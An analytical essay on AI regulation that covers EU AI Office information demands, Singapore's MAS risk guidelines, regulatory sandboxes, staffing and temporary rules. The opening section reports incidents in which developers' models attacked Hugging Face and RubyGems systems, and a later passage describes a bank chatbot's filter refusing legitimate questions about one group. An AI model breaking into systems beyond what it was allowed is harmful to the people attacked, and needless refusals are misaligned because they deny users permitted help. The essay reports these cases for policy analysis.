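The contrast between the thin disclosures of the first year and the requests and replies since August does not show that formal powers made developers more candid, partly because the most striking disclosures came before the powers took effect. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack 12 days before the Commission could fine it, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents a few days before. These disclosures do not establish that developers are candid without the threat of punishment, because both companies knew that the powers were coming and the threat may have influenced them before it took legal effect.

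The incidents also changed what developers had to disclose. For most of the first year, the Commission had no known break-ins of this kind to ask about. A company that easily seemed cooperative when nobody asked about anything embarrassing may seem evasive once its models have attacked someone. A difference in apparent cooperation between the two periods could therefore reflect harder questions rather than a change in candour.

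Other pressures grew at the same time:

- Hugging Face and independent researchers investigated the incidents and published what they found.
- Current and former employees of AI companies publicly raised concerns about safety.
- Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies agreed in mid-September to strengthen their safety work, and six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment at the end of the month.
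- In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents, as Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported.
- The AI Office itself opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed more cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly, and announced a new internal process for reporting incidents faster. Earlier that month the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, so its powers may have contributed to OpenAI's decision. But researchers had published their account of RubyGems only five days before, and OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to act. With one regulator, a handful of companies and so many changes within three months, nobody can separate the effect of the Commission's powers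 from the rest.

A comparison group would help, such as similar developers that faced the same incidents and publicity but not the Commission's powers. No such group exists, because every leading developer wants to sell in the EU. A partial substitute would be to compare what one company told the Commission about an incident with what it told the British institute, which cannot fine anyone. But both bodies would have to release confidential replies, and the company would know that information given to one might reach the other.

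The copyright requests may provide better evidence, at least about compliance. The training-data summaries are public, so anyone can count how many of the 30 or so companies publish one after receiving a formal demand. The Commission had already asked some of them informally and got no answer, so the two kinds of request can be compared for the same companies on the same subject. Lawsuits could still affect the result, and publishing a required summary is not voluntary disclosure. But if most of the companies that ignored the informal request for up to a year publish within a few months of the formal demand, the threat of a fine is the most likely explanation.

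## How findings become rules, and how regulators build expertise

The European Commission now holds answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but those answers will protect people only once officials use them in guidance, decisions or law. Outsiders can seldom follow how officials do this. Singapore is an exception, because its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published what it had seen at banks before drafting guidelines on AI.

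### Singapore's path from review to guidelines

In mid-2024 MAS carried out a thematic review of how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. It did so to gather good practices and share them with the industry, according to *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Banks were using AI to detect fraud, flag suspicious transactions and predict which products customers might want. They were more cautious with generative AI, which they were mainly trying out as an aid to staff.

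In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines that built on the review, as Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) notes. The table compares the practices MAS saw with the proposal, as summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*.

| Subject | What MAS saw at banks in 2024 | What it proposed for financial firms in 2025 |
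|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A number of banks had committees drawn from several departments | The board and senior management oversee AI risks, with clear accountability |
| Inventory | Most banks kept a formal record of where they used AI | Firms that build AI into their business keep an accurate, up-to-date record |
| Risk rating | Banks considered impact, complexity and how much they relied on the AI | The same three factors as a minimum, rated before and after safeguards |
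| Checks before use | Independent validation or review by another developer, depending on the risk | Independent review, scaled to the risk |
| Skills | Banks were training staff and executives | Firms make sure that staff are competent and regularly review whether they have enough capacity |

The risk ratings are the best evidence that the review shaped the guidelines, because MAS took three factors that banks already used and made them the minimum for everyone. The review may also have influenced the definition of AI. MAS had found considerable ambiguity about what counted, and its proposal excluded calculators and other tools that only follow fixed rules. The review probably affected the content of the guidelines more than the decision to write them, since MAS had been working with the industry on AI principles since 2018 and might well have issued guidelines anyway.

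The biggest change was in the status of these practices. In 2024 they were examples that other firms "should take reference from", and in 2025 they became supervisory expectations for every financial firm, including insurers and payment companies. A firm that ignores MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can consider this when assessing the firm's risks, so the guidelines work much like American bank supervisors' findings.

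The banks in the review had little to fear from the ratchet effect because they were showing MAS practices they had already paid for. The cost of a stricter standard would fall mostly on firms that lacked those practices, much as the cost of the aerosol ban fell mostly on S.C. Johnson's competitors. A review meant to collect good practices is also a weak test of candour, because a bank could contribute a great deal without mentioning a model that had failed.

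MAS kept working with the industry while it considered responses to its proposal. In March 2026 it published a risk management toolkit that it had developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Those firms could tell MAS which controls worked in practice. But large firms with their own AI departments may have described controls that suit their size, and a small insurer that copies the toolkit could end up with committees it doesn't need.

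MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, replacing its proposed 12-month transition period with two stages. Firms must meet the expectations on oversight, inventories and risk ratings by 7 October 2027, and those on staff, technology and controls over the life of an AI system by 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The industry gained an extra year for what is probably the most expensive part, since testing and monitoring every important model costs more than writing a policy.

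The final guidelines also hold firms accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported. This gives a bank a reason to demand a developer's test results before buying a model. MAS could then learn about the model by examining the bank, although a small bank has little power to make a leading developer share them.

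The guidelines will apply in full more than four years after the review. The 2024 paper mentioned GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as current models, and the banks it described were using generative AI mainly to summarise documents, help with coding and answer staff questions. The guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance on agents they need (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). In July 2026, MAS and Singapore's banking association also set up a taskforce on the cyber risks of the most capable models. Broad guidelines go out of date more slowly than technical rules, but a regulator that relies on one review will still be describing outdated systems.

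### What sandboxes protect

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator can learn about a product before the company sells it. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox for AI. It also protects participants from fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and terms and follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

Suppose the company with the faulty address filter tests its chatbot in a sandbox and tells the authority that the filter fails in long conversations. If it has kept to the plan, the authority cannot fine it under the AI Act for a breach during the test. But the protection has several limits:

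- It covers fines under data protection law only if the data protection authority actively supervised the test and gave guidance on complying with that law.
- People whose addresses the chatbot revealed can still sue for damages.
- The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot reduce.
- A company that hides the fault could hardly claim to have acted in good faith.

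The protection therefore rewards candour about breaches during the trial, but the authority can still use what it learns to argue for stricter rules. The protection may also be of little use to the leading developers. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods of EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries set up sandboxes. EUSAiR excludes general-purpose AI models because the AI Office supervises them centrally.

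Data protection authorities have run sandboxes for several years. In one, Norway's authority worked with the national welfare agency on a tool to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The authority concluded in 2022 that the agency probably had a legal basis for using the tool, but that the basis for training it on earlier claimants' data was less certain. An enforcement inspection would probably not have found this gap, because the agency had not yet started using the tool. But the authority could not close the gap itself, because that would take new legislation.

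Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells participants in its sandbox that an accidental breach within the agreed plan will not immediately lead to enforcement action. One of the first participants was Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities. Jisc used the sandbox to develop a code of practice for universities that analyse students' data to identify those who may need support. Other organisations learned from Jisc's work through this code, without any change in the law. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, cannot suspend EU data protection law for participants, so its sandbox offers them advice.

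These cases show that sandboxes can reveal gaps in the law and produce guidance, but failures are harder to find than successes because regulators like to publicise their successes. Sandboxes have the longest record in finance. Buscemi and colleagues cite Allen's 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms led to broader improvements in regulation. They conclude that a sandbox needs aims set in advance, a record of negative results, evidence reported in comparable forms, and a route by which findings can change guidance or rules.

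### How lessons are meant to reach EU law

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how learning under the AI Act is supposed to work. Companies have to work out what the Act's general requirements, such as "robustness", mean for a particular system. National authorities, standards bodies and the AI Office collect what companies learn and pass it to the Commission, which can propose changes to the law. The title refers to a bathtub-shaped diagram by the sociologist James Coleman, in which influence runs down from society to individuals and back up.

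Many companies will assess their own high-risk systems, and each will probably get better at it, but what they learn about the law will mostly stay inside the company. A sandbox provides a formal way to share these lessons, because the authority and the company produce an exit report. But the Commission can read the report only if both agree, so a company can prevent it from seeing an embarrassing one.

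*MARLA* divides the same process into five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. Lawyers and engineers first translate a legal requirement into a test, then run it and report the result. Authorities compare results from many systems, and finally companies or officials change their practices, standards or rules. The two papers share authors, and one *MARLA* author works at the European AI Office, so the papers do not independently support each other.

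Buscemi and colleagues tried out the early stages at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, which has a customer chatbot called Berry. The bank's customer service staff wrote more than 100 test questions in English, French and German, covering eleven categories such as country of origin. Thousands of test runs showed no open discrimination, but Berry's safety filter sometimes refused questions about one group while answering similar questions about another.

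Nobody had designed the tests to find this, and the researchers had to adapt their tools before they could process Berry's answers. The bank decided to change the chatbot to refuse fewer legitimate requests. Other companies' filters may well have the same fault, but the finding wasn't shared beyond the bank, because the Act limits formal reports to serious incidents and certain monitoring duties. The faulty address filter could also go unreported if the company repaired it before anyone suffered serious harm.

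A second trial, of an AI agent from the Italian start-up Covenance, got further. The agent helps companies assess data protection risks. EUSAiR's lawyers played the part of the national authority, and a Luxembourg research institute tested the agent. The institute found that users could initially trick it into accepting incomplete answers to its checklist, and that its performance differed between English, Italian and French. Covenance added safeguards and agreed to test the agent in every language it planned to use.

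The mock authority also learned from the trial that the cost of running the model, which Covenance had to pay, limited how many tests the team could carry out. If other sandboxes work this way, regulators will get the most evidence about companies that can afford the most testing. Buscemi and colleagues write that EUSAiR would refer this finding to the AI Office, which could then change the rules for sandboxes. They do not report that the Office has done so, and they acknowledge that their cases do not show that using *MARLA* improved the outcome.

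For general-purpose models, findings pass through fewer bodies before they become rules, because developers deal directly with the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities. The Commission therefore hears developers' admissions, can fine them and proposes new laws. This should help lessons reach rule-makers quickly, since it doesn't depend on separate bodies sharing information, which the FAA's two groups failed to do over MCAS. But it also gives developers more reason to worry about the ratchet effect.

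### Whether postponing rules buys learning

In July 2026 the EU postponed several parts of the AI Act, including the duties for high-risk systems. In principle, regulators could use the extra time to learn, and the dates give some idea of how much they can expect to learn.

| | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
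| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original timetable, sandboxes could have opened as late as the day the first duties began. They must now open at least four months before those duties begin, which is an improvement but barely enough time for one trial. For the products in the last row, the gap is still twelve months. Authorities must send their first annual report a year after a sandbox opens, so the first report on a sandbox that opens on the deadline will be due in August 2028, eight months after the duties for recruitment software begin.

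Some countries will have evidence earlier. Spain chose twelve projects for a pilot in 2025 and has since published guides to help companies comply with the Act. But the postponement also delays much of the evidence that regulators wanted, because the high-risk duties would have made companies document their systems and test them against legal requirements. Buscemi and colleagues note that, as a result, the evidence from sandboxes and these assessments "does not yet exist in mature form".

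The delay does give standards bodies more time to write the technical standards that companies will rely on, which were running late. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn against rushing them, because a detailed standard that fixes the meaning of "robustness" too early may not suit the next generation of systems. That is a reasonable argument for postponing detailed technical requirements, but a weaker one for postponing the duty to keep records, because the records would show what those requirements should be.

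Singapore's two-stage schedule makes better use of the time than the EU's delay. By October 2027, financial firms should have an inventory of where they use AI and how risky each use is, a year before they have to meet the expectations on testing and monitoring. If the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) examines those inventories during that year, it can see which controls matter most. The EU could have done something similar by keeping the original date for basic records and delaying only the requirements that depended on unfinished standards.

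### Money, staff and the Scientific Panel

Regulators also need people who can understand what companies tell them. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, had an operating budget of $15 million in July 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of President Trump's AI action plan, Axios reported, so its budget was about 18% of that. The estimate covers all of CAISI's work under the plan, and the shortfall for model testing alone could be larger or smaller. For comparison, Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023.

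Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. A bigger budget would help, but governments cannot match the salaries at leading developers, and recruits may not want to spend their best working years reading risk summaries. Unlike universities, governments can offer them access to unreleased models.

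The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. They also funded research, promoted the use of AI and coordinated national authorities, and only one of the Office's original five units was devoted to AI safety. Far fewer than 125 people could therefore examine a leading model. An office of that size can write to 30 companies at once but would struggle to study the replies as closely as METR's small team studied a single question at Anthropic over eleven weeks.

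A Scientific Panel of 60 experts supports the AI Office. It can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can respond by evaluating the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Its members must be independent of AI developers, which protects their judgement but excludes many of the people who know the models best.

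The panel could notice a fault that the AI Office had not thought to ask about, since its 60 experts will have read and tested more than a small unit can. But they serve part-time, and the information they have limits the quality of their alerts. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the panel might take over some of the role that national authorities play for other AI systems, but they regard this as untested because the panel has no supervisory powers of its own.

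Sometimes the missing expertise is in law rather than AI. In the Covenance trial, the testers understood language models but had no specialist in data protection law. They wrote the test cases themselves and assumed they knew the correct answers. A regulator that hired only machine learning engineers could make the same mistake and accurately measure something the law does not require.

### Borrowed staff, shared testers and review dates

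Secondments are one way to ease the shortage. A developer's engineer could spend a year at a regulator, or an official could spend a year with a company. The engineer would know what to ask to find out which safeguards a company had rejected, and the official would learn how staff make decisions before a release. The obvious risk is divided loyalty, especially if the engineer expects to return to the company or the official hopes for a job there. Keeping secondees away from cases that involve their own employer would help, but with only a few leading developers, almost any case affects the employer or one of its rivals.

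In a related arrangement in Singapore, MAS's Future of Finance Institute began work in November 2026 to help firms share practical experience of AI and develop good practices for AI agents. Its interim chief executive, Alan Lim, also heads MAS's office for financial infrastructure and AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*). Lim can bring what he hears at the institute directly to MAS. But a firm may be reluctant to describe an AI agent's bad behavior to an institute run by an official of its supervisor. An official who spends long enough helping firms adopt AI may also start to see rules mainly as obstacles.

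Regulators can also share testers. The EU funds testing facilities that work with many companies, so their staff can recognise a fault they have seen elsewhere. This is cheaper than building a laboratory in each of 27 countries. But regulators that all use the same tests may all miss the same faults. At the Luxembourg bank, the researchers found the uneven refusals with a test meant for something else. If every authority had used a standard test that counted only offensive answers, all of them might have passed Berry. Giving a second team a small budget to test whatever it likes would reduce this risk.

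Review clauses require lawmakers to return to a rule after a set time. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The postponement leaves less evidence for the first report, which will cover only about twenty months of duties for recruitment software and twelve months for machinery. A review also gives companies a date to organise their lobbying around. It can encourage candour if companies believe that good evidence could lead lawmakers to loosen a rule as well as tighten it, because a developer could then gain from showing that an expensive safeguard achieved nothing.

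None of these methods obliges anyone to act on what a regulator has learned. American transport law addresses this problem with a duty to reply. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot write safety rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. The proposed US AI Safety Board would benefit from a similar rule, because otherwise no agency would have to respond to its reports. If the AI Office had such a duty, it would have to respond to EUSAiR's finding about the cost of tests.

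### Whether waiting for evidence favours industry

Critics of exploratory inspection can fairly object that companies can profit from selling unsafe products while regulators learn. Developers also control much of the evidence that officials are waiting for. Delay gives users and investors a stake in the existing product, as Collingridge warned. In Singapore and the EU, the industry got more time before the hardest requirements applied.

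Companies can also influence what regulators learn. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite research showing that participants in standard-setting have very unequal resources, which can produce standards that favour what is feasible or marketable over stronger protection of people's rights. They defend a limited period of legal uncertainty because it lets companies and officials work out what a requirement means in practice, but they do not accept this as an excuse for deliberately vague rules.

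The objection applies most strongly when companies have no obligations during the wait. Before deciding which safeguards to impose, a legislature can require companies to keep records, report incidents and give inspectors access, as California did with the disclosure duties in SB 53. These duties burden companies, but they make it harder for a company to prolong the wait by withholding evidence.

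A temporary rule can go further by making it more expensive for developers to withhold what they know than to share it. Suppose a regulator knows that chatbot filters fail in long conversations, but only the developers know how to repair them, and a good repair costs £5 million a year (the figures here are invented). If the regulator waits for evidence before it acts, a developer saves £5 million a year by staying silent. If the regulator instead limits the length of conversations until a developer proves that a repair works, and the limit costs the developer £8 million a year in lost business, staying silent costs it £3 million a year more than coming forward with a repair.

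A temporary rule can do harm if the regulator has misunderstood the problem. Limiting the length of conversations might annoy millions of users and protect few people if the filter fails just as often in short ones. The rule should be easy to replace and no broader than the evidence supports. For a severe risk, such as a model that can break into hospitals' computers, a government may reasonably accept a cruder rule than it would for a chatbot that gives bad shopping advice.

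Companies also have to believe that the temporary rule will take effect. The EU postponed its high-risk duties for recruitment software by 16 months, only weeks before they were due to begin. A company that had already tested its software and trained its staff had spent the money early, while a competitor that had done nothing gained more time. If companies expect another postponement in 2027, they will have less reason to bring their problems to a sandbox before the new deadline.
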